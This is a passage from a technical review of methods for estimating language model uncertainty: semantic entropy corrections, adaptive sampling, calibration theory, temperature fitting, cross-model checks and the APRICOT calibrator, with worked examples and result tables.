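Good-Turing estimation addresses the problem of how much a sample has missed, which ecologists face when they count species. It estimates the total probability of unseen meanings as the number of meanings that appear exactly once, divided by the number of samples. In the example, only Melbourne appears once, so the estimate is $1/10 = 0.1$ and the estimated coverage $C$ is the remaining 0.9.

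The Chao-Shen estimator uses this coverage to correct the entropy. It multiplies each observed share $p_c$ by $C$, and gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

$$-\sum_c \frac{C p_c \ln(C p_c)}{1-(1-C p_c)^M}$$

In the example, this gives 1.00 nats. McCabe and colleagues changed the coverage estimate to also use the eigenvalue score, which reduced the error for Llama 3.1 on BioASQ from 1.3 to 0.9 nats.

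None of these three corrections helps when all ten answers agree. The sample then contains only one meaning, and it appears more than once, so Miller-Madow adds nothing, Good-Turing estimates the probability of unseen meanings as 0, and the Chao-Shen entropy is 0. But if the model gave that answer only 74% of the time, all ten samples would still agree on it about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). So when ten answers agree, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model gives that answer at least 74% of the time. With five agreeing answers, the lower limit is 55%.

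Grouping errors can also distort the corrections. If all ten answers mean the same thing but the entailment model puts one of them in a separate group, that answer appears to have a rare meaning. Good-Turing then assigns a 10% probability to unseen meanings, which may not exist.

A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect errors better. Without a correction, ten answers split six to four have an entropy of 0.67, and ten split eight, one and one have an entropy of 0.64. The Miller-Madow correction raises these to 0.72 and 0.74, which reverses their order. The model's true distribution may well be more spread out in the second case, but an answer that appears eight times out of ten is probably safer than one that appears six times.

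### Estimating the number of unseen meanings

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, designed a method called SHADE for users who can afford only a few samples. It has five steps:

1. Estimate the unseen probability from the meanings that appear once and those that appear twice. In the example this gives 0.14. Dividing the three observed meanings by the remaining 0.86 gives an estimate of 3.5 meanings in total.
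2. Make a second estimate from the graph of similarities by adding up $e^{-\beta\lambda_k}$ over the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. Like the eigenvalue score, this is a soft count of meanings. The constant $\beta$ controls how little the larger eigenvalues count.
3. Combine the two estimates. If the estimated coverage is high, SHADE takes an average that gives more weight to the first estimate as coverage rises. If coverage is low, it takes a smoothed version of the larger one.
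4. Add the Miller-Madow term, which is 0.1 in the example, to the number of meanings. The paper's text describes this as a subtraction, but its formula adds the term.
5. Scale down the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings, and calculate the entropy with a formula like Chao-Shen's.

Pan and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from four small open models and used the number of distinct meanings among them as the reference. They checked how closely they could estimate this number from smaller samples. Separately, they measured how well SHADE's entropy detected wrong answers, using four datasets and two kinds of correctness label.

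| Samples | Mean error in the number of meanings: simple count | Mean error: SHADE | AUROC: uncorrected entropy | AUROC: SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

SHADE estimated the number of meanings better than a simple count at every sample size, but it clearly improved error detection only with five samples. With ten, uncorrected entropy detected errors better. SHADE's AUROC fell by 0.015 between eight and ten samples, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise.

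How the entropy estimate is implemented may affect AUROC more than whether it is corrected for few samples. The paper defines discrete semantic entropy as uncorrected entropy over the meaning groups, yet it reports separate AUROCs of 0.649 and 0.705 for the two with ten samples. That gap is larger than any difference between SHADE and uncorrected entropy in the table.

The reference count is also imperfect. A meaning with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and any errors in grouping the 100 answers affect the count.

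The evidence on kernel language entropy also conflicts. It and the eigenvalue score were among the best methods for detecting errors in tests by McCabe and colleagues, but in tests by Pan and colleagues, kernel language entropy did worse than uncorrected entropy at all three sample sizes.

### Choosing the number of samples as answers arrive

Drawing the same number of samples for every question wastes some on easy questions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) instead keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy and updates it after each answer. Sampling stops when the variance of this distribution falls below a chosen limit, so questions whose entropy is harder to estimate get more samples.

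The basic version of the method starts with a small constant count for every possible meaning and adds the observed answers. Suppose only two meanings are possible and every split of probability between them is equally plausible at the start. The expected entropy is 0.46 after two agreeing answers and 0.25 after ten. Uncorrected entropy is 0 in both cases, so only the Bayesian estimate reflects how many answers agreed.

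The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 other questions to estimate how often each number occurs. This requires many sampled answers but no correctness labels.

The tests covered three open models and four datasets. With two samples for every question, the Bayesian estimate had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76. When the number of samples could vary, the Bayesian method needed 59% as many samples as the earlier method to detect errors equally well.

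However, the full method also uses each generated string's probability as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning, and Ciosek and colleagues call this key to its good results. Users of the newest commercial models cannot get these probabilities. The basic version needs only counts, but the 59% figure does not apply to it. The study also labelled answers by word overlap, which may have distorted the comparison.

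Adaptive sampling can reduce the number of samples further when the goal is only to find the model's most common answer. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) simulated this using 40 recorded answers per question. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, some versions of its method stopped after a single sample and found the most common answer at least 95% of the time, using over 80% fewer samples than an earlier adaptive method. But a single sample does not show how much the answers to a particular question vary, so the same reduction is not possible when measuring uncertainty from text.

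*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a similar approach to measure how often a model succeeds on a benchmark, rather than the uncertainty of a single answer. In an evaluation with 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, this approach removed between 57% and 97% of the attempts, depending on the setting, without changing the overall conclusions.

A simple rule, such as stopping once three answers agree, needs no Bayesian calculation, but it changes how an agreement score should be interpreted. If a model names Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20%, its first three answers agree in 52% of cases, and sampling then stops at 100% agreement. Anyone who uses such a rule should therefore also use it when collecting the labelled answers for recalibration.

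### Comparing short answers without a similarity model

When answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, a program can compare them directly. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) call the entropy of such answers "answer instability" in *When Models Hesitate*. The program extracts the final answer from each response, treats equivalent forms such as 26 and 26.00 as the same, and counts exact matches.

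They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts, sampling each model five times per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were 50 maths problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 30 instructions with a constraint that a program could check, such as writing a sentence without digits. The most common of the five answers counted as the model's answer.

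| Samples | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Keeping only the cases where all five answers agreed would have raised accuracy from 80.6% to 90.5%, while leaving 19% of the cases unanswered. But in 40 cases the models gave the same wrong answer all five times, so this filter would have missed 40% of the errors.

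AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.66 for multiple choice, 0.68 for maths and 0.96 for the constraints. The constraints figure is less useful than it looks because the "answer" extracted from each response was whether it satisfied the constraint, which is also the test of correctness. A user with a program that extracts this answer could use it to check the response directly.

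Arana and colleagues report that answer instability performed about as well as semantic entropy, but their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, so the two measures were almost the same. The result supports using exact matching for short answers but does not show that longer ones can be handled without a similarity model.

Exact matching fails on open text because it counts every new wording as a new answer. Asking the model to end with a short answer in a fixed format avoids this problem for many factual questions, but not for a summary or a biography, because a short answer would leave most of the claims unchecked.

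## When agreement among samples matches accuracy, and when it does not

An entropy of 0.80 does not tell a user how likely an answer is to be right. Two simple formulas turn a set of sampled answers into a number between 0 and 1 without any labels. The agreement share is the fraction of the answers that fall in the largest meaning group. The other formula takes the exponential of minus the semantic entropy (SE):

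$$\text{agreement share} = \max_c \frac{n_c}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{entropy-based confidence} = e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$$

The agreement share and the entropy-based confidence both equal 1 when all ten answers agree and 0.1 when all ten differ. But if seven answers name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the agreement share is 0.7 and the entropy-based confidence is $e^{-0.80} = 0.45$. The entropy-based confidence is never higher than the agreement share, and equals it only when all the groups are the same size. So if one of them is calibrated on ordinary questions, the other is probably too high or too low.

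The right confidence also depends on which answer the user receives. If the group shares were exactly the probabilities that each city is right, the majority answer would be right 70% of the time, but an answer drawn at random from the ten would be right only $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 54\%$ of the time. The entropy-based confidence of 0.45 would be too low for both. But if a model's answers agree more often than they are right, a formula that gives lower confidence may be closer to the model's actual accuracy.

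*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy-based confidence of three open models, using eight answers per question. The table gives the ECE before further training.

| Dataset | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.095 |
| NQ-Open | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.151 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.301 |
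| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.256 |

For the Llama model, the same formula had an ECE of 0.295 on HotpotQA, nearly four times its ECE on TriviaQA. The model got only 19% of the HotpotQA answers right, so underconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.19. The formula must therefore have been overconfident on at least some answers, and the agreement share would have been even more overconfident.

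### Why training on text can calibrate agreement

Theory gives a reason to expect the agreement share to be calibrated for some models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call a model semantically calibrated if, on questions where its most probable meaning has a probability of 70%, that meaning is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The agreement share estimates the probability of that meaning from a limited number of samples.

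Agreement among samples tends to overstate a model's confidence when there are few samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common answer makes up 62% of ten samples on average, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 12 percentage points on such questions. With fifty samples, the number Nakkiran and colleagues used, the excess is about 6 points.

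Their argument concerns base models, which have only learned to predict text and have had no further training as assistants. This training lowers the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability it gives to the actual text. Suppose that on a certain set of questions a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that meaning by 0.64, and rescaling so that everything adds up to 1, would lower the 70% to 60%. The average loss on the right answers would fall from

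$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) = 0.696 \quad\text{to}\quad -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) = 0.673$$

leaving aside the part of the loss that depends on wording, which does not change. Miscalibration therefore means that a simple adjustment would have improved the model. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the converse also holds: a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

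The next step is to assume that training on text finds the improvements that are easy to learn. Under this assumption, no simple change would make the model better, though it may still fall short of the best possible model.

The last step asks when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to shift probability between meanings by changing the probability of each token. Let $g$ be the chance that an answer beginning with a given token ends up with the majority meaning. The adjusted probability of that token is then proportional to

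$$\text{old probability} \times (1 - g + 0.64\,g)$$

When the majority answer is Canberra, the first token "Sydney" has $g = 0$, and its probability rises by a third. "Canberra" has $g = 1$, and its probability falls by 14%. "The" could begin either answer. If its $g$ is 0.7, its probability stays the same, and the adjustment happens later in the sentence. For these changes, the model needs an estimate of $g$ before it has written anything. That estimate depends on how likely the model is to name each city, not on which city is right.

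Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the first step and prove weaker versions of the other two. The theory still makes testable predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Training with rewards can undo this calibration because it no longer minimises the loss on text. Reasoning before answering can also undo it, because a model that has to work out a sum can't predict at the first token what its answer will be.

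More than 650 experiments tested these predictions on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Each model answered in a few words, in a full sentence or with step-by-step reasoning, at a temperature of 1.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence made little difference. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model is wrong more often, but its answers also vary more, so its agreement share can still be reliable.

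To test this explanation, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers to GSM8K problems would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The add-on can be trained and checked without knowing the correct answers, but this requires the model's weights, so users of a closed model can't do it.

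### Where the argument stops

Many models further trained as assistants were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the cause is preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two responses. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were both fairly well calibrated, but a third version that had also gone through preference training was much worse. Unlike pretraining and imitation, preference training does not minimise the loss on text.

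Base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others because separate chains of reasoning went wrong in different ways. Assistant models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Agreement can therefore overstate or understate a reasoning model's accuracy.

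The theory also assumes that questions are similar to the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. In Tian and colleagues' earlier results, the ECE of GPT-4's agreement share was far higher on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, which fits this expectation. GPT-4 was not a base model, however, so preference training may account for part of that error.

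The theory does not cover commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, because their training includes reinforcement learning and because users cannot switch off their reasoning. Their agreement shares might still be calibrated on some tasks, but checking this requires labelled answers.

Rewarding a model for right answers can also remove the variation that sampling relies on. Yu and colleagues point out that such training usually gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whether the wrong answers differ or are all the same, so nothing discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer. Their results suggest that this harm is avoidable, since training for correctness alone changed the average ECE of the three models very little, from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral.

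Yu and colleagues then added a second reward. For a right answer, it is the fraction of the other seven answers that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, the fraction that disagree. If three of the eight answers are wrong, each gets 5/7 when they are identical and 1 when they all differ. Adding this reward cut average ECE to 0.108, 0.111 and 0.130 for the three models and raised AUROC for each.

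The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If all eight answers are the same wrong one, they all earn zero, which is also the average, so the reward can't train the model to stop giving that answer. It can only keep a model from reaching that point.

### Fitting the temperature

The agreement share depends on the sampling temperature. In the earlier single-token example, the model names Canberra 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at 2. At most one of these percentages can match the model's accuracy on questions of that kind. Researchers have still mostly used a fixed temperature, such as 0.5 in the first study of semantic entropy or 1 in the 2024 study.

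*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* compared these two values with a temperature fitted to each model and task. It covered three open assistant models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. The researchers adjusted the temperature, a single number, to improve the model's predictions of the tokens in reference answers. They then sampled new answers at the fitted temperature.

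Both fixed values gave poor calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the fitted temperature improved it. On SQuAD, where the models could read the relevant passage, calibration was already good, and fitting mainly improved the ranking of answers. The AUROCs of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen2.5 7B show the size of the effect:

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
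|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

Temperature scaling never changes the AUROC of a finished score, but sampling at a different temperature can, because it produces different answers and therefore a different ranking.

Two more flexible methods, one of which sets a separate temperature for each token, did worse overall. The researchers think this is because a flexible method can reduce its loss by fitting common filler words that don't affect the answer. The theory of semantic calibration suggests why the simple method works. Fitting a temperature minimises the same kind of loss as the original training on text, so it may undo some of the effect of preference training.

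The researchers in this study graded leniently. They took up to four answers from the largest group and counted the model as right if any matched the reference, judging matches partly by word overlap. This probably raised the measured accuracy and made the model look less overconfident, though they used the same method at every temperature.

Users of the newest commercial models can't apply this remedy. They would need the model's raw token scores to fit the temperature, and they would then need to set the temperature themselves, which many providers no longer allow. A user who can set the temperature but can't see the scores could still search for a good value by trial and error. Testing five temperatures on 300 labelled questions, with ten answers per question at each temperature, would take 15,000 responses.

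The remaining option is to recalibrate the group shares after sampling, for example by raising each share to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. With $T = 2$, this lowers a share of 0.7 in the Canberra example to 0.52. If all ten answers agree, however, the share stays at 1 for any $T$. Platt scaling can map unanimous agreement to a lower confidence, such as 0.9, but it gives every unanimous answer the same confidence. Sampling at a higher temperature might have produced alternative answers to some of those questions and not to others.

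### The same wrong answer every time

A model that repeats a wrong answer in every sample has an agreement share of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, the same as a model that repeats a right one. More samples, a better entailment model, or a correction for unseen meanings would not help distinguish the two. In the test by Arana and colleagues described earlier, 40 of the 101 wrong answers were the same in all five samples.

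Models make some of these errors on questions they can answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions a model could answer reliably by asking each one six times, five of them at a temperature of 0.5, and keeping those where all six answers matched the reference. They then asked these questions again with differently worded instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate answers.

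The new wording led the models to answer 4% to 14% of these questions wrongly. Of those errors, between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. For Mistral 7B and its assistant version, semantic entropy gave the following percentages:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 11% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 23% | 31% |

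The increase after assistant training agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings on calibration. The larger Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

In these percentages, "high certainty" means the score was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, not that every sample agreed. The percentages also cover only errors on questions the model could answer correctly. In six attempts, Llama 3.1 8B never gave the reference answer to 31% of the TriviaQA questions, while errors on questions it could answer made up about 3% of the dataset. The percentages therefore don't show how often models repeat a wrong answer when they can't give the right one, which is the more common kind of error.

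Rewording the question can expose the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, because the models had given the right answer six times under a different prompt. A user who divides ten samples among several prompts would see some disagreement. Rewording works less well for confident errors, which are more likely to recur. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for randomly chosen errors. If the model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer under every prompt.

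Training a model to predict its own errors may not solve this problem either. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it, even though the test questions came from topics left out of the training.

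The researchers then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which depends only on how concentrated a model's answers are:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{entropy over the options}}{\ln(\text{number of options})}$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among three others, one of which is right. Its accuracy on this question is 0.02, but its consistency is 0.82.

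On unfamiliar topics, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on held-out medical subjects, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never fell below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems were very similar to the training problems, confidence followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic answered questions about science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again.

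One explanation, from Yax and colleagues, is that a model can check its answers only against what it has learned, and its training text contains errors. It may therefore be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one, and unable to tell them apart. On familiar topics it can distinguish them better because it has learned in training where it tends to fail.

If this holds more widely, a trained model's stated confidence adds little to repeated sampling on new topics, because both reflect how consistently the model answers. The evidence comes from small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Reasoning might allow a model to detect and correct contradictions, but these experiments could not show that.

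For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. They found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

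Other faults would not necessarily show up as disagreement. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact (2026) separately found that several models gave misinformation about false claims online both before and after the charity wrote about them. Answers given weeks apart can also differ because the facts or the model changed, so asking a question daily doesn't measure the same thing as taking ten samples at once.

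### Comparing answers with another model

A second model can expose an error that the first one repeats, provided it does not make the same error. The user asks both models the question and checks whether their answers mean the same thing. This is most useful when the first model's answers all agree, because more samples from it are unlikely to reveal an error.

Suppose a fraction $e$ of the first model's unanimous answers are wrong. When the first model is right, the second gives the same answer with probability $a$. When the first is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer with probability $s$. The error rate among the answers on which they agree is

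$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{both agree}) = \frac{e\,s}{e\,s + (1-e)\,a}$$

Arana and colleagues' results include 421 unanimous cases, of which 40 were wrong, so $e$ is 0.095. If a second model gave the same answer in 90% of the cases where the first was right, the results would depend on $s$ as follows:

| Errors that the second model repeats ($s$) | Error rate when both agree | Errors missed, out of 40 |
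|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 20 |
| 90% | 9.5% | 36 |

In the last row, the second model agrees equally often whether the first is right or wrong, so its agreement gives no information about whether the first is right. In every row, the comparison also falsely flags 38 right answers. A more accurate second model would reduce these false alarms, but it might not lower $s$, which depends on whether the two models share mistakes.

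In Simhi and colleagues' results, on questions that both models in a pair could answer, shared errors made up 9% to 16% of all the errors made by either model. If the two models made equally many errors, roughly 17% to 28% of each model's errors fell on questions that the other also got wrong. If the errors were independent, that share would have equaled the error rate on these questions, which was only 4% to 14%.

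Most of one model's errors did not recur in the other, which is encouraging for comparing their answers. When both models are wrong, they may also give different answers, which the comparison would still catch. But the estimate leaves out questions that one or both models can't answer, where their failures overlap much more. The overlap in the models' knowledge suggests that when one couldn't answer a question, the other couldn't either about 80% of the time on TriviaQA and 90% on Natural Questions. Disagreement in such cases is a useful warning, but it doesn't supply the right answer.

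The greatest risk comes from mistakes that are common in the training text. The theory of semantic calibration suggests that base models learn to reproduce the distribution of answers in that text, so two models trained on much the same text should tend to repeat the same misconceptions. Models can also share omissions. In Full Fact's example of the UK's differing rules, several models gave the same kind of oversimplified answer. A second model from another developer may help, but developers use much of the same public text.

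Differences in style can also look like disagreement, so it helps to ask both models for a short answer in a fixed format.

To judge how useful a particular second model is, the user has to estimate $s$ on labelled questions from the same task. Only the first model's unanimous errors count towards this estimate, and these can be scarce. Arana and colleagues found 40 in 520 cases. If the second model repeated half of those 40, the standard error of $s$ would be about 0.08, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

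## APRICOT: a second model trained to predict the first one's errors

Sampling the target model repeatedly cannot reveal an error it makes every time, but a record of its past mistakes might. If the model has often been wrong about outlaws of the American West, its next answer on the subject deserves some doubt, even if ten samples agree. A calibrator is a second model that learns from such a record. Given a question and the target model's answer, it estimates the probability that the answer is right.

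*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduced the calibrator APRICOT, short for "auxiliary prediction of confidence targets". It uses only text from the target model. Once trained, it needs only one answer to each question.

### How APRICOT works

Training has five steps:

1. The target model answers several thousand questions, and an automatic rule marks each answer right or wrong.
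2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each question.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups questions whose embeddings lie close together. It works out the number of clusters itself and can leave out questions that fit nowhere.
4. The share of right answers in each cluster becomes the training target for every question in it.
5. A small language model, DeBERTa, learns to predict this target from the question and the answer.

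If $\hat p_i$ is the calibrator's output for question $i$, $C(i)$ is the cluster that contains the question, and $y_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\Bigl(\hat p_i - \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j \in C(i)} y_j\Bigr)^2$$

Suppose a cluster contains eight questions and the target model gets five right. The calibrator's training target is 5/8, or 0.625, for all eight, including the three the model got wrong. If the calibrator outputs 0.9 for one of the eight, the loss is $(0.9 - 0.625)^2 = 0.076$.

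Most clusters in the original study were much smaller than this. Ulmer and colleagues set a minimum of three questions, which was also the most common size. One cluster contained questions about how many fluid ounces there are in a pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. Another was looser and combined questions about the origins of golf and basketball with questions about countries where people love rugby.

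Small clusters give noisy targets. If a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question, three answers will be all correct or all wrong 28% of the time, which gives a target of 1 or 0. Training on thousands of questions averages out much of this noise, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the targets.

The targets also limit what the calibrator can learn about a single answer. In a cluster of $m$ questions, each answer contributes only $1/m$ of its own target, so the best possible prediction is

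$$\frac{1}{m}\,P(\text{this answer is right}) + \frac{m-1}{m} \times \text{expected accuracy on the other questions}$$

Suppose the calibrator could detect with certainty that an answer was wrong, but the target model was right 80% of the time on the other questions in the cluster. The best prediction would still be 0.53 in a cluster of three and 0.70 in a cluster of eight. Larger clusters make the targets less noisy but also less specific to the answer.

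The calibrator can instead be trained on whether each answer is right or wrong, which is the same as using clusters of one. This is better in theory, because the ideal prediction is then the probability that this particular answer is right, but a calibrator with limited training data may learn to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Ulmer and colleagues therefore tested both kinds of target.

### The original experiment

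The target models were GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B (a chat model built on Llama 2), both now outdated. For each model, Ulmer and colleagues trained one calibrator on 12,000 questions from TriviaQA and another on 12,000 from CoQA, then tested each calibrator on 1,500 other questions from the same dataset. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the TriviaQA questions and 55% of the CoQA questions right.

The table shows the results for GPT-3.5. Its API returned token probabilities at the time, so the researchers could also compare APRICOT with the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the text of its answer.

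| Source of confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | CoQA: ECE | CoQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT, cluster targets | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| APRICOT, right-or-wrong targets | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Stated percentage | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Token probabilities with Platt scaling | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

APRICOT ranked answers best on both datasets. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated percentages had a lower ECE than APRICOT but were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CoQA, where GPT-3.5 was right much less often, its stated percentages were badly calibrated and nearly useless for ranking.

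The calibrator helped even more with Vicuna. APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on CoQA, while Vicuna's stated percentages scored 0.52 and 0.53, barely above chance.

Some of the low ECEs for stated confidence in this study look wrong. When Vicuna stated its confidence in words on CoQA, the reported ECE was 0.00 and the Brier score was 0.45. Perfectly calibrated confidences can't have a Brier score above 0.25, the score for stating 50% on answers that are right half the time. A score of 0.45 implies an average gap between confidence and accuracy of at least about 0.2. The two figures may cover different answers, or the ECE calculation may have dropped confidences of exactly 1, the value assigned to "very high". The ECE of 0.01 for GPT-3.5's percentages doesn't conflict with its Brier score, but it may have the same fault.

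The correctness labels are another weakness. The rule marked an answer right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3 or if it contained the reference answer word for word. A long answer that mentions several possibilities can meet the second condition without singling out the right one. A calibrator trained on such labels learns to predict which answers the rule marks right, and it scores better for doing so when it is tested with the same rule.

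### Are cluster targets better?

Cluster targets gave a lower ECE than right-or-wrong targets for both models on both datasets, but they clearly improved the ranking only for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA.

However, the comparison was not quite fair. When training on right-or-wrong targets, Ulmer and colleagues gave right and wrong answers equal total weight. GPT-3.5 got 85% of TriviaQA right, so each wrong answer counted 5.7 times as much as a right one. An ideal calibrator trained this way would output 50% for an answer with an 85% chance of being right. This underconfidence may explain much of the calibrator's ECE of 0.14 on TriviaQA. On CoQA, the weighting would shift confidences by at most five percentage points, so it can't explain all of the ECE of 0.13.

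A later comparison found no general advantage for cluster targets. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) compared APRICOT with several calibrators trained on right-or-wrong targets, for 12 open models across four question-answering datasets and four prompt styles. They did not weight the answers in this way. No method was best in every case, but the calibrators with right-or-wrong targets beat APRICOT more often than not. The study used at most 2,000 training questions per dataset, which probably put APRICOT at a disadvantage, since it needs enough questions to form meaningful clusters.

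The best method overall in this comparison used right-or-wrong targets with focal loss, which gives less weight to answers that the calibrator already predicts well. If the calibrator gives probability $p$ to the actual outcome, the loss is proportional to

$$-(1-p)^2 \ln p$$

Unlike with squared error, predicting the true probability does not minimize the expected focal loss. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the calibrator predicts about 58%. A calibrator that fully minimized this loss would therefore be underconfident. Focal loss can still help if a calibrator trained on little data would otherwise be overconfident, because the two errors partly cancel out.

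### What the question alone gives away

Ulmer and colleagues also trained versions of APRICOT that saw only the question. Their AUROCs were well above chance:

| Target model and dataset | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.82 |

ECE was slightly lower in all four cases when the calibrator wasn't shown the answer. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, including the answer barely helped. The calibrator had mostly learned which kinds of question GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong.

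A calibrator can score well by judging only how hard the question is. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, and the target model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard, and it gets 30% right. A calibrator that ignores the answers and outputs 0.9 for easy questions and 0.3 for hard ones has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.81. But it gives every answer to an easy question the same confidence, including the 10% that are wrong. If the target model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" once and "Sydney" the next time, both answers get the same confidence.

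Such a calibrator is still useful for deciding which questions to send to a person or a stronger model, even before the target model has answered. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), confidence estimates made before the attempt had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91 on one benchmark for four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But such estimates can't help choose between two answers to the same question, or find the rare mistake on an easy question.

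Researchers can measure how much a calibrator learns from the answer by comparing different answers to the same question. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) did this for a newer calibrator that works from text and, where the question includes them, images. The test used 397 questions that at least one of seven target models got right and at least one got wrong. A calibrator that ignores the answer would score 0.5 on this test.

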